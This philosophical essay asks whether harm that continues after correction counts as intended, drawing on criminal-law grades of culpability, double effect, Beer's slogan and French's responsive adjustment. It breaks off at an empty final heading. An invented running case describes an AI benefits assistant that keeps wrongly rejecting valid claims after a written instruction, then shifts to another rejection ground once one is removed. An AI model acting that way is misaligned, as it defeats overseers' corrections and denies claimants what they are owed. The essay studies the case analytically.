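# When a System Keeps Causing Harm After Correction: Does the Harm Count as Intended?

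## The question, the terms and a worked case

In law and moral philosophy, an intended harm is one that an agent acts in order to bring about. Most harms come instead from carelessness or bad luck, or are side effects of something else the agent wanted, and courts and ordinary people usually judge them less severely. Critics often argue that such a harm counts as intended if it continues after someone has pointed it out, because it can no longer be called an accident. People argue this way about landlords and police forces, and they could make the same argument about an AI system that repeats an error after correction.

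The claim is that a harm which continues after correction has become intended. The standard view is that what an agent intends differs from what it causes and from what it foresees. The New York bus system emits billions of pounds of carbon dioxide, but Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that its purpose is still to transport New Yorkers. The simplest of several defences of the standard view is that an agent's aims predict what it will do next, while its side effects mostly do not.

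### System, harm, correction, notice

A system here is any standing arrangement of people, rules or software that repeatedly produces the same kind of decision, such as an office or an AI model. A person with a settled habit is close enough to count. One system can be part of another, and accusers are often unclear about which one they mean. Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the letters stand for the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does"). A reader had complained that his government raised house prices on purpose. Alexander replies that the country probably has an affordable-housing bureau that makes homes slightly cheaper than they would be without it, while other forces push prices up. The complaint would be false of the bureau even if it were true of the government.

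This report takes its account of harm from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A 2024 OECD paper, as reproduced by beSpacific, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, and breaches of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. The definition does not depend on what anyone intended, so an investigator can establish the harm before arguing about intention. OECD's *Name it to tame it* adds that harms need sorting by type and severity. For example, a wrongly refused benefit is an economic harm, and its severity might range from a week's delay to a lost tenancy.

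Quality managers use the word "correction" more narrowly than this subject needs. In a glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a correction removes a detected fault, for instance by reworking the item, while a "corrective action" removes the fault's cause. The European Union Agency for Railways, under *Preventive action*, quotes the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the predecessor of ISO's *Quality management* (2026), on corrective action, which serves to prevent recurrence. This report uses "correction" in that second sense, for any act meant to stop a harm from recurring, whether a message, a standing instruction, further training or a redesign. These acts differ in what they can change in an AI model. An office that reopens sixty wrongly refused claims and pays them has made amends to sixty people, but it has not made a correction in this sense, because the next sixty claims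 will be wrongly refused too.

A system has notice of a harm once someone has told it about the harm in a way that could inform its next decision. Commercial law requires less. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Commercial Code*, a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from the circumstances, and a sender can "notify" someone who never learns the fact. An organisation has notice from the time the news reaches the individual handling the transaction or, if its internal routines are poor, from the time the news would have reached that individual under reasonable ones.

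Those rules settle who bears a loss in a business deal, and nobody should apply them wholesale to judgments about a state of mind. But they show that an organization can receive a message without it reaching the decision-maker, which matters for AI. An audit report in a manager's inbox gives notice to the manager, but not to the AI model that handles the claims, unless somebody changes what the model works from.

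### Four grades of mental state

The most convenient scale for states of mind comes from American criminal law. The American Law Institute drafted the *Model Penal Code* as a template for state legislatures, and *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show its influence. Section 2.02 of the Code sets out four grades, from most to least culpable. They replace older words such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*.

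One example covers all four. A man waters the plants on his balcony, and the water runs down onto the washing of the woman below.

| Grade | What the grade requires, as to a result | The man on the balcony |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is his conscious object | He waters at noon because her sheets are out and he wants them wet |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the result is practically certain | He only wants to water the plants, but he sees the sheets and knows the pots always drip |
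| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | He knows she often hangs washing there, and waters without looking |
| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk and is not | It has never crossed his mind that the pots drain on to anyone |

The lower two grades also require a gross lapse, measured against what a law-abiding or a reasonable person would have done, and a court might well decide that wet sheets do not qualify. Proof of a higher grade satisfies a requirement for a lower one, but not the reverse. In the Code, "intentionally" means purposely, whereas knowledge is ordinarily enough for "wilfully".

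Philosophers and lawyers also distinguish direct from oblique intention, terms that go back to Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A person directly intends a result if it is their end or a means to their end, which corresponds to purpose. If the man soaks the sheets so that the woman will move her washing line out of his view, he directly intends wet sheets, although he doesn't want them for their own sake. A person obliquely intends a result if they act while practically certain that it will follow, but it is neither their end nor a means to it. This corresponds to knowledge. Recklessness and negligence are not intention of either kind.

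Bentham's definition of oblique intention was broader than the modern one. In his example, Sir Walter Tyrrel is hunting with King William II and shoots at a stag, although he sees that he is as likely to kill the king. Bentham classes the king's death as obliquely intentional. By the modern standard Tyrrel was reckless, because an even chance is far from practical certainty. The stricter modern definition is better, since under Bentham's, every side effect that looked likely beforehand would count as intended in some sense.

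American law is inconsistent on whether knowledge amounts to intent. Crump, in *What Does Intent Mean?* (2010), compares the Code with the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs. Under the Restatement, a person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about or know that it is substantially certain. One of its illustrations is an aluminium smelter whose owner knows that the fluoride it emits will damage the neighbours' land, and regrets this. The owner causes the harm intentionally under the Restatement but only knowingly under the Code, though the owner's state of mind is the same. A fair number of disputes over whether a persistent harm is "intended" are probably disputes about how to define the word.

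The certainty test is harder to apply to a system that handles thousands of cases, because the Restatement's commentary confines the test to harm that will fall on a particular victim, or on someone within a small class of potential victims in one area. A landowner who commissions a high-rise can be sure that some workers will be seriously injured, but does not intend those injuries. Crump finds it ironic that a boss who sends two or three employees into a toxic room may intend their injuries, while a boss who sends many thousands through it over the years may not, though the two think exactly alike. He is right that they think alike, but some limit of this sort seems necessary, because without one every railway company would intend its accidents.

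### Three readings of "becomes intent"

Suppose the woman pushes a note under the man's door to say his water is soaking her washing. He reads it. A month later her washing is still getting wet, and she says he is now doing it on purpose. She could mean any of three things.

On the evidential reading, his persistence is evidence of an intention that already existed. This is an ordinary way to reason. Crump observes that intent can be proved only by an admission or by circumstantial evidence, and carrying on after a complaint is circumstantial evidence. Its strength depends on how often people without the intention would carry on too. In a made-up example, ten of a hundred such neighbours are spiteful and ninety are merely careless, and nine of the spiteful ones and forty-five of the careless ones ignore the note. Among the fifty-four who persist, nine are spiteful, so persistence raises the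 chance of spite from one in ten to one in six. That is some evidence of spite, but well short of proof. Astral Codex Ten has a similarly modest version of the claim about organisations, which is that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people leave it unchanged, we should consider that it may serve a hidden one. Alexander accepts this version but objects to treating the hidden purpose as the only possible explanation.

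On the stronger, constitutive reading, persisting after correction is what makes the harm intended, so there is no earlier state of mind to look for. A commenter named Rob comes close to this view in the same collection when he argues that people who keep a system running, knowing what it produces, have tacitly accepted those results as its true purpose. Bentham's discussion of a related matter counts against this reading. He held that an act can be intentional at one stage and unintentional at the next, and that the earlier stages matter only as evidence of whether the consequences were intended. A man who aims at your cheek and puts out your eye will struggle to prove that he did not mean to hit the eye, but that difficulty does not change what he meant.

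The accountability reading holds that whoever persists may be blamed as if the harm were intended, whether or not it was. Someone who holds the standard view can partly agree. The best-known application of that view is the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause as a side effect a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, showing that a harm was merely foreseen does not show that the agent was not responsible for it, and plausible versions of the doctrine require agents to minimise such harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Both views therefore allow the man to be blamed for not buying drip trays, but blaming him as though he had aimed the watering can needs a separate argument.

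In fact, the man waters every evening, whether or not there is washing on the line, because his tomatoes need it. He is sorry about the sheets but has not got round to buying trays. On the evidential reading, the woman was wrong, because his persistence pointed to a purpose he never had. On the constitutive reading, she was right, and his reason for watering is irrelevant. On the accountability reading, she may treat him as she would a spiteful neighbour without making any claim about his motives. The readings also differ in the opposite case, where a neighbour soaks the sheets out of malice from the first day and nobody ever tells him to stop. He intends the harm, although he has not persisted after correction.

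On any reading, the note changed the man's position. Before it, he may have been merely negligent. Once he has read it and sees the sheets below him as he holds the can, he acts with knowledge. That moves him up two grades on the scale to oblique intention, one below purpose.

### The benefits office

This case and its numbers are invented. A benefits office uses an AI assistant to decide claims. Auditors take 1,000 valid claims and find that the assistant has wrongly rejected 60 of them, 50 for "missing documents" and 10 for "doubtful identity". The office issues a written instruction to stop, and in a second audit of 1,000 the auditors find 54 wrongful rejections. The office then removes "missing documents" from the grounds the assistant can use to reject a claim. In a third audit, the auditors find 50 wrongful rejections, all for doubtful identity.

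| Audit of 1,000 valid claims | Missing documents | Doubtful identity | All wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before any correction | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Second, after the written instruction | 44 | 10 | 54 |
| Third, after removal of the documents ground | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The second audit shows persistence, meaning that the harm continues at a similar rate after a correction. The rate was 5.4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent before. The third audit also shows substitution, in which the same harm returns by a second route after the first is blocked. If the removal had simply let the affected claims through, about 10 wrongful rejections should have remained. Instead, rejections for doubtful identity rose by 40, and the total fell by only 4. The counts alone do not show that the claimants who would once have failed on documents are the ones who now fail on identity.

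Several explanations fit this table. The assistant may be reacting to a feature that untidy but valid files share, and rejecting them under whatever heading it can still use. The written instruction may never have reached it. Or a manager may be content with a tool that happens to save money. The office and the assistant may also be blamed separately. Anyone in the office who read the second audit and kept the assistant running had good reason to expect more wrongful rejections, but could not tell whose files would be rejected. That looks like knowledge, subject to the Restatement's difficulty about large classes of victims. Purpose would require more, such as a spending target that the rejections helped to meet.

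### The order of judgment

Whoever has to judge such a case, in a court or at a manager's desk, should proceed in this order:

1. Name the system, the harm and the reading of "intended" on which the accusation relies.
2. Check that the harm is a pattern and would not arise by chance or from a few odd cases.
3. Check that the correction reached whatever makes the decisions, and could have changed them.
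4. Test whether the system aims at the harm or produces it on the way to something else.
5. Judge the AI model on the results of that test.
6. Judge the organisation separately, on what its people knew and what they did next.

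## Principles that treat uncorrected harm as intended

Accusers seldom say which of the three readings they mean, and usually appeal to a general principle instead. Teachers and parents use the everyday rule that anyone who carries on after a warning must mean to. Critics of institutions quote a slogan from management theory, that the purpose of a system is what it does. Thirdly, a philosopher writing about an air crash argued that people who fail to correct their conduct become responsible for harm they never meant to cause. These principles support different readings, and only the everyday rule is directly about intention.

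### The everyday rule

The Cyberbullying Research Center's *The Case for Including Intent in a Definition of Bullying* defends a definition of cyberbullying that requires the harm to be "willful". Elizabeth Englander, a fellow researcher, had objected that this makes teachers work out what a pupil was thinking. The paper offers an easy way to find out. If someone makes the pupil aware that the behaviour is hurting another child and the pupil continues, "it's clearly intentional".

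He uses himself as an example. Suppose he keeps making the same joke at someone's expense, and the other person laughs along and never admits that it hurts. He may be rude, but he isn't a bully. Once a teacher tells him that the joke hurts, he should apologise and stop, and if he makes it again, he has shown that he means to hurt the other person.

This is the evidential reading, with the warning as a test of intent. The test works fairly well in a school because teasing offers a pupil little besides the hurt it causes. Pupils lose nothing by stopping, so most of those who were merely thoughtless will stop, and those who carry on are more likely to mean harm than those who started. The test can still fail. A pupil with Tourette's syndrome may go on shouting insults however often a teacher explains the harm. A pupil who teases a classmate to make his friends laugh may want only the laugh.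 After the warning he knows that the classmate will be hurt, which makes the hurt obliquely intended, but it need not be his aim. The hurt is "clearly intentional" only if that phrase covers whatever a person knowingly causes.

A reader's comment under the article describes a harder case, in which a manager berates an employee in front of colleagues to get more work done, and continues even though people tell him that he is making the workplace toxic. By the everyday rule he is a bully, because he has had notice and has persisted. Yet the Cyberbullying Research Center author replied that he would not necessarily call it bullying if the manager was dealing with poor performance, though it might be. The author was probably right to hesitate, but then the rule fails. The case is doubtful because the manager has another purpose, and the rule was supposed to spare teachers from looking into purposes.

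The author also loosens the rule when responding to an example from Lori Ernsperger, another speaker at the conference where the discussion began. In the example, teammates harass a sixteen-year-old tennis player with diabetes for a year about his snack breaks and visits to the nurse. He gives up tennis, and the school decides that the teammates did not mean it. The author answers that this was not bullying if they did not realise they were hurting him, but that it would be intentional if a reasonable person would have known. On the Model Penal Code's scale, that is only negligence, three grades below purpose. "He was told", "he must have known" and "he should have known" are separate accusations, but people move from one to the next without noticing.

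### Stafford Beer and the purpose of a system

The slogan comes from *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) by Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. Beer held that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. In a 2001 address at the University of Valladolid, printed as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), he called the slogan a statement of bald fact and a better starting point than attributions of good intention or moral judgement, though people who use it to accuse someone tend to forget that he set aside moral judgement too.

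Beer's own examples were personal grievances. A car company saved on stock by moving spare parts between its repair shops as they needed them. This was so slow that his car developed new faults, which needed other parts, before his local garage could finish the first repair. He speculated that for the company this was a system for tying up as little capital as possible in spare parts, but for him it was a system for not supplying them. He also lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and the small diesel train that took him there was full of noisy tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail, and that the purpose of the diesel train was to stop him working or smoking on the way.

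Beer admitted that such examples might be absurd, but thought they supported the idea that an observer imputes a purpose to a system. Quality Digest quotes him as saying that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Beer and the car company impute different purposes to the same arrangement, and on his account neither is wrong. This matters to anyone using the slogan to prove intent, because intentions don't depend on the observer in that way. If a parts manager wanted Beer to go without his car, that was true whoever was looking, and if no manager did, Beer's irritation couldn't make it true. As Beer meant it, the slogan describes effects as they appear from a given position, so it supports none of the three readings.

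Donella Meadows, another influential writer on systems, offers a more careful version in *Thinking in Systems*. She advises watching how a system behaves to learn its purpose. If a frog turns right and catches a fly, then turns left and catches a fly, then turns round and catches another, its purpose has to do with flies and not with turning. Some philosophers test for a goal in much the same way, by asking whether the result stays constant while the route to it varies. Meadows also says that if a government proclaims its interest in the environment but spends little money or effort on it, protecting the environment is not its purpose. She judges the government by its spending and effort and doesn't mention the state of the environment. A government that spent heavily on the environment but still had filthy rivers would therefore meet her test for having that purpose, though not Beer's.

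Meadows also says that a system may have a purpose that nobody in it intends. No one intends a society with rampant drug addiction and crime. But desperate people want relief, dealers and bankers want money, and governments ban the drugs and send in the police. Together they form a system in which addiction is very hard to eliminate. Berrisford, in *Meadows' generalizations*, fairly complains that Meadows blurs functions with purposes, and perhaps aims with outcomes. But a critic who cites her as proof that officials want people to be addicted has misread her.

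The popular version makes a stronger claim. In *Systems*, the blogger Anil Dash (2024) recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are precisely what it was designed to do. The word "designed" implies a designer, which Beer had left out. The blogger nelhage thinks much of the disagreement over the slogan comes from confusing two uses of it. Engineers use it as a reminder to study what a system actually does, which is close to a truism. Others use it to infer a motive, treating a sufficiently persistent harmful pattern as prima facie evidence of hidden intent. This second use is the evidential reading, and nelhage adds that one has to weigh it against other evidence.

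### The dispute of 2025

In April 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the slogan on Astral Codex Ten by listing what would follow if it were literally true. The purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit carbon dioxide, and the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients. The hospital tries to cure everyone and often fails because cancer is hard to cure. So a system can keep producing a bad result for decades without anyone in it wanting that result, either as a side effect, like the buses' exhaust, or because its task is hard. A complaint wouldn't change much in either case, since the hospital, for example, already knows that it fails a third of its patients.

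Charles Lehman replied by defending the slogan in its negative form, that a system's purpose cannot be something it constantly fails to do. Alexander answered in a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten with the example of Iran's intelligence agency, which consistently fails to keep Israel out of the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes the agency's purpose is to keep Israel out will expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli messages, and will predict its behaviour far better than someone who is not allowed to assume this. Alexander made a similar point about the hospital, which would adopt a cheap and easy policy that raised its cure rate. If the rate were rising to 70 per cent and an adviser suggested bringing it back to 66 by getting a doctor to relapse into alcoholism, the hospital would fire the adviser.

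A commenter called Ersatz defended the slogan differently, arguing that the people in charge considered the side effects and went ahead anyway, so the side effects are as much a part of the purpose as the benefits. Alexander asked him to imagine a New York carbon dioxide department that exists to emit as much of the gas as it can, and people sometimes ride motorcycles along its pipes. Like the bus system, it emits carbon dioxide and moves people about, but nobody would call the two the same. Ersatz had in effect given a fairly accurate description of oblique intention but called it purpose.

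Rob, the commenter who argued that continuing a system with known results means tacitly accepting them, quoted a joke about a man who complains that coyotes keep eating his outdoor cats and that he has to keep getting new ones from the shelter. His neighbour replies that it sounds as if he is just feeding shelter cats to coyotes. This is probably the best case for the constitutive reading in the exchange, since "I only wanted a pet" seems like no answer after the fourth cat. But the man does want a pet, and he would be delighted if one survived. He has lost his excuse, as the man on the balcony did when he read the note, and the accountability reading can explain that without claiming that he wants the cats to die. Alexander conceded that the point makes sense against someone who thinks good intentions exempt a system from change, but he doubted that many such people exist. He predicted that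 defenders of homelessness services would say that the services need more money or that somebody else is to blame.

The fullest reply came from Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*. He grants that hospitals and armies face hard constraints, but argues that the slogan is useful where incentives produce the bad outcome and a different structure would produce a better one. Civil servants may sincerely want to make rapid change, but the Civil Service rewards caution and slowness, so what it does is the best guide to its purpose. Reddy separates the goals of individuals from the purpose of a system because otherwise one would have to decide whether to count the goals of the founders, the present leaders, or the staff who mainly want promotion. Alexander had already answered a shorter version of this argument in his follow-up. He said that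 "purpose" and "goal" mean the same thing, and that it is clearer to say that the Civil Service aims at change but its incentives prevent it.

Reddy's condition is more useful than his talk of design and purpose. If a better structure would give a better result, the difficulty of the problem is no longer a defence, and whoever could have changed the structure bears some responsibility. This lends some support to the accountability reading, but it doesn't establish intention, because Reddy allows that a structure can be "designed" to produce bad outcomes without anybody having done so consciously. One of his examples of purpose is a bird's wings, which nobody designed.

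One commenter took the slogan to mean only that a system reliably produces an outcome, as if somebody had designed it to, and that a minor patch is therefore unlikely to help. On this view, harm that survives a patch is a sign that the cause lies deeper in the rules, regardless of anyone's motives. Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed asking whether the system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad. Alexander found the test interesting but pointed out that people in the same organisation may answer differently. If a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the board and the donors might agree to the change, but the chief executive would not.

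Alexander's weaker claim is that persistent failure may point to a hidden purpose. It allows other explanations, such as hard trade-offs or capture by special interests, until somebody has looked closely. The second use nelhage describes goes slightly further, because prima facie evidence in law is enough to settle a point unless the other side answers it. That may be a reasonable burden for an organisation that controls its own records, but it only determines who has to explain the failure.

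### French's principle of responsive adjustment

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. The philosopher Peter French (1984) recounts a Royal Commission's findings in *The Principle of Responsive Adjustment in Corporate Moral Responsibility*. Captain Collins had plotted his route the night before, using coordinates from a briefing. It ran down the open water of McMurdo Sound, with the mountain about 27 miles to the east. Some six hours before departure, airline staff changed the last waypoint in the computer, which moved the track onto the mountain. Nobody told the crew. They probably met a whiteout, in which the light makes snow-covered mountains look flat, and never recognised what was in front of them. The Commission blamed the airline's procedures more than any individual. The division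 that planned flights wrote none of its decisions down, and the chief executive ran the company by word of mouth.

French accepts that nobody at the airline intended a crash or weighed the possibility of one against the trouble of keeping records. If moral responsibility requires intention, the airline was not morally responsible for the deaths, though it caused them and might owe damages. He thinks people ordinarily also consider what the culprit does next. Under his principle of responsive adjustment, someone who has caused harm unintentionally may be held responsible for it if they later choose to act in ways likely to cause it again. A continuing incapacity, for example, can still excuse them.

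By French's account, Air New Zealand did choose to carry on. After the Commission reported in 1981, the airline kept blaming the pilot and defending its unwritten procedures. It stopped flying to Antarctica, but French did not think that was enough, because the same division still ran every scheduled flight in the old way. His principle depends on the failure to adjust, so he could reach his verdict without a second crash, whereas the everyday rule and Beer's slogan both require the harm to continue.

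He traces the idea to Aristotle, who did not blame people for straying slightly from the right course if they did not make a habit of it. He also draws on the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who wrote in 1876 that in morality the past is real because it is present in the will. He combines the two ideas in an invented example. Sebastian gets drunk without meaning to and drives his car on to Quincy's property. If he changes his ways, we excuse the damage. If he sobers up, learns what he did and deliberately goes back to the pub to get drunk, we may also blame him for the first evening, because it no longer looks like an accident out of character. There is no time limit, so someone who realizes decades later that an old practice was harmful has to adjust from then on or answer for the past.

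The principle can also clear a company. *A Principle of Responsive Adjustment* (French, 1984) describes how Sharp's Australian company advertised its microwave ovens as approved by the Standards Association of Australia. In fact, a state electricity authority had approved them under the association's general standards for electrical equipment, and the association had no standard for microwave ovens. The sales manager did not know the difference. The technical staff would have known, but company procedure did not require anyone to ask them. After a prosecution, Sharp changed its procedures so that technical staff checked advertisements before publication. French considers that enough to rule out moral responsibility. But his principle applies only to harm that was unintended to begin with. A company that had lied on purpose could not clear itself by changing its procedures afterward, so a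 judge still has to determine what the company originally intended.

### Can a later failure change an earlier act?

French denies that a later failure can make an earlier act intentional, so he rejects the constitutive reading for the original harm. He also denies that the failure is strong presumptive evidence of an earlier intention, and so offers little support for the evidential reading. He defends a version of the accountability reading by arguing that a present intention can "retrieve" a past act.

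French starts from the fact that people intend their acts under some descriptions and not others. One can stretch a description of an act to include its consequences, so that pulling a trigger becomes killing a judge. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect. French stretches descriptions backwards to include earlier acts, so that when Sebastian gets drunk on his second visit to the pub, he is also getting drunk *again*. Because he remembers the first evening, he cannot claim that he intended to get drunk but not to get drunk again. His intention therefore includes the earlier episode and, French concludes, affirms it.

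That last step is weak. A woman who has crashed her car and later drives to work knows that she is driving again, but she does not affirm the crash by doing so. French could reply that she has slowed down or had the brakes repaired. But then the precautions make the moral difference, not her knowledge that she is driving again.

Two airlines with the same unwritten procedures could suffer the same crash on the same day, after which only one changes its procedures. On French's principle, only the airline that keeps its procedures is responsible for its passengers' deaths, although the crashes were alike in every respect. A simpler explanation of the difference is that this airline is to blame for knowingly exposing new passengers to an unjustified risk after the crash. That is recklessness, which can be very grave, and identifying it does not require reassessing the crash itself.

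The simpler account doesn't explain why the families of the dead may well feel that the refusal to change wrongs them as well as next year's passengers. A more modest version of French's idea can explain this. Saying "It was a mistake" normally implies a promise to try not to repeat it, and someone who breaks that promise loses the excuse. The later failure therefore changes what others may hold against the airline, but the crash remains unintended. The Aristotelian strand is harder to fit in. If Sebastian's second spree shows that the first was in character, it is evidence of what he was like all along, so he was already blameworthy on the first evening and people only found out later.

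French goes beyond his own limits in the note. He writes that if Sharp had not changed its procedures, there would have been a clear ground for calling the advertisement an attempt to swindle the public, as one judge did, and he describes such an attempt as an intentional corporate action. But the manager who approved the advertisement had confused two public bodies, so it was not a swindle, whatever the company did the following year. Anyone who cites French to prove intent is relying on that note, which goes against the paper's argument.

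French's verdict on the airline also depends on accepting the Commission's diagnosis, which the airline disputed. French mentions that an appeal court had already overturned the Commission's finding that the executives' testimony was "an orchestrated litany of lies". An organisation that honestly believes a report is wrong has not refused correction in the same sense as one that agrees with the report and does nothing. Its belief may be careless or stubborn, but that requires separate evidence.

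### The benefits office after the second audit

After its first audit, the benefits office sent out a written instruction, but wrongful rejections fell only from 60 to 54 per 1,000 valid claims. Whether the remaining rejections count as intended depends on which principle is applied.

| Principle | Reading it supports | Result after the second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday rule | Evidential, though better for knowledge than for aim | The office had a warning and the harm went on, so the harm is intentional |
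| Beer's slogan, as he meant it | None | The system rejects 5.4 per cent of valid claims, whatever anyone wants |
| Alexander's weaker claim | Evidential, in a mild form | A hidden purpose, such as saving money, is worth considering |
| French's principle | Accountability | No verdict yet on the first 60 rejections |

The everyday rule fits this case badly because a pupil who is warned about teasing is the one doing it and can decide to stop. Here the auditors warned the managers, but the assistant makes the decisions. The managers could switch the assistant off, but every claimant might then have to wait longer, so they have a reason to hesitate even if they don't want valid claims to fail.

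Under Beer's slogan, a finance officer could describe the assistant as a system for deciding claims cheaply, and a rejected claimant could describe it as a system for not paying benefits. Neither description establishes what anyone in the office intends, but under the slogan the office can't answer the audit by citing its mission statement. Alexander's version applies when people leave a failing system unchanged, whereas this office did try something. The suspicion of a hidden purpose would be stronger if the managers now read the figure of 54 and did nothing.

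Under French's principle, too, whether the harm counts as intended depends on what the office does next. French asks for measures "calculated to prevent repetitions", and after the first audit a written instruction could count as one. Sending the same instruction again would not, because the office has now seen how little it does. Removing "missing documents" as a ground for rejection is a real adjustment, even though the third audit will show that it is nearly useless. But French's argument depends on Sebastian remembering the first evening, so an assistant that carries no record of the first audit into its next decision cannot reject a claim "again" in French's sense.

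## Why intent is usually kept apart from effect

None of these principles shows that a repeated harm was the purpose of somebody's action. Most philosophers of intention treat that as a separate question, which depends on the agent's reasons for acting. On their view, an agent can fully foresee an enormous effect without intending it. The view has serious opponents, and ordinary people don't follow it as strictly as philosophers do.

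### Reasons for acting

Bentham explained the difference by what moves a person to act. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, a result is directly intentional if the prospect of it was one of the causes that led the person to act. The result need not be the person's final goal, so if Tyrrel had shot the king only to rob his body, he would still have directly intended the death.

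In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, offers a test that is easier to apply. He asks whether the action would have failed, at least in part, if the result had not come about. In one of his cases, a Mr Barrett set off a bomb against a prison wall to help his Fenian friends escape, and killed twelve people living nearby. A court convicted him of murder. Barrett would have failed if the wall had stayed up, but his plan would have gone just as well if everybody had survived. On Duff's test, therefore, he did not intend the deaths, even if he foresaw them. Likewise, the man on the balcony would not have failed if the sheets had stayed dry.

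Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person can reject the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that". Answering "For no particular reason" doesn't reject it, because the person accepts that he was doing the thing and says only that he had no further aim. Anscombe also points out that one action has many descriptions, and that the agent may know of some and not others. Before the note came, the man on the balcony knew that he was watering tomatoes, but perhaps not that he was soaking sheets.

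Anscombe's main example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. If he is a murderer, repeatedly asking him "why?" will reveal his plan: he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Michael Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe, notes that an agent reasons in the reverse order, from the end to the means. But suppose the man merely knows that the water is poisonous, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, this answer doesn't mark the poisoning as intentional, because poisoning people is not something he does for a reason, though his indifference is monstrous. She also asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. He surely can't, since any murderer could then defend himself by saying he was only doing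 his job, so the answer to "why?" has to be true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a version closer to the case of correction, in which the man learns of the poison and keeps pumping. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Duff explains how both can be true. People *intend* only what they act in order to bring about, but they also bring about *intentionally* any foreseen effects that gave them a reason not to act. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows that she will leave footprints, but it would be odd to say that she marked the snow intentionally unless there was a reason to leave it untouched. If there was, others may ask her to justify what she did. In Duff's phrase, she intended to cross the lawn "despite the fact that" she would mark it. Duff's sense of "intentional" is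 therefore close to oblique intention, but it leaves out effects that don't matter to anyone.

Duff adds that the agent doesn't get to decide which effects matter. He describes an examiner who fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will end the student's career. Some people will say he intentionally ruined her career and needs to justify it. He may reply that his job is to assess the thesis and that her career is not his concern. They agree about what was in his mind but disagree about what examiners should consider. Saying "he did it intentionally" is therefore partly a moral judgment, unlike saying "he did it in order to ruin her career."

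### The two bombers

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Two pilots want to weaken an enemy country. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in order to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried about this a great deal and decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both pilots expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber kills them as a means to his end.

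Bratman explains the difference by the role intentions play in planning. Someone who intends a result has to work out how to achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view that it is irrational to intend an end and believe that some means is necessary to it, but not intend the means. Terror Bomber therefore needs to know when the school is full and which bombs will destroy it. Strategic Bomber needs to know what will destroy a factory, but does not need to think about how to kill children.

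An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose both pilots are considering a troop movement that would be useful in itself but would alarm the enemy into evacuating the school. Terror Bomber has to reject it or give up his raid. Strategic Bomber can order the troop movement and still bomb the plant, and he will be relieved that the school is empty.

Finally, someone who intends a result keeps track of it and adjusts if it seems likely to fail. If the children move to another building while the planes are in the air, Terror Bomber changes course to follow them, whereas Strategic Bomber flies on to the plant. Anscombe makes the related point that a person who does one thing so that another will happen cannot calmly accept that the second won't happen. If Terror Bomber learned that his bombs would kill nobody, he would no longer have a reason to drop them on the school.

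None of this depends on how either pilot feels. Terror Bomber may grieve for the children, and Strategic Bomber may hate them and be glad that they will die, but as long as Strategic Bomber's plan is to destroy the plant, he will not follow the children if they move across town. This is the best argument for keeping intent apart from effect, because it shows that intention affects what people do and is more than a private feeling that an accused person can deny. But the difference appears only when circumstances change, which makes intent hard to judge. If the children stay where they are, the two raids may cause the same destruction.

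The doctrine of double effect attaches a moral rule to the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence if he aims to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. A traditional version sets four conditions for an act with a good and a bad effect:

- The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
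- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Terror Bomber fails the third condition, and also the second, since he intends the deaths. Strategic Bomber may pass all four, but only if the plant matters enough. Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, adds that such an agent must accept extra risk, or give up part of the benefit, to reduce the harm. If Strategic Bomber could save the children by flying lower and risking his own life, he may well have to. Bratman points out that one can accept the commonsense distinction between the pilots without believing that it matters so much morally. The distinction is about psychology, so it could hold even if the moral rule is wrong.

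### What a correction adds

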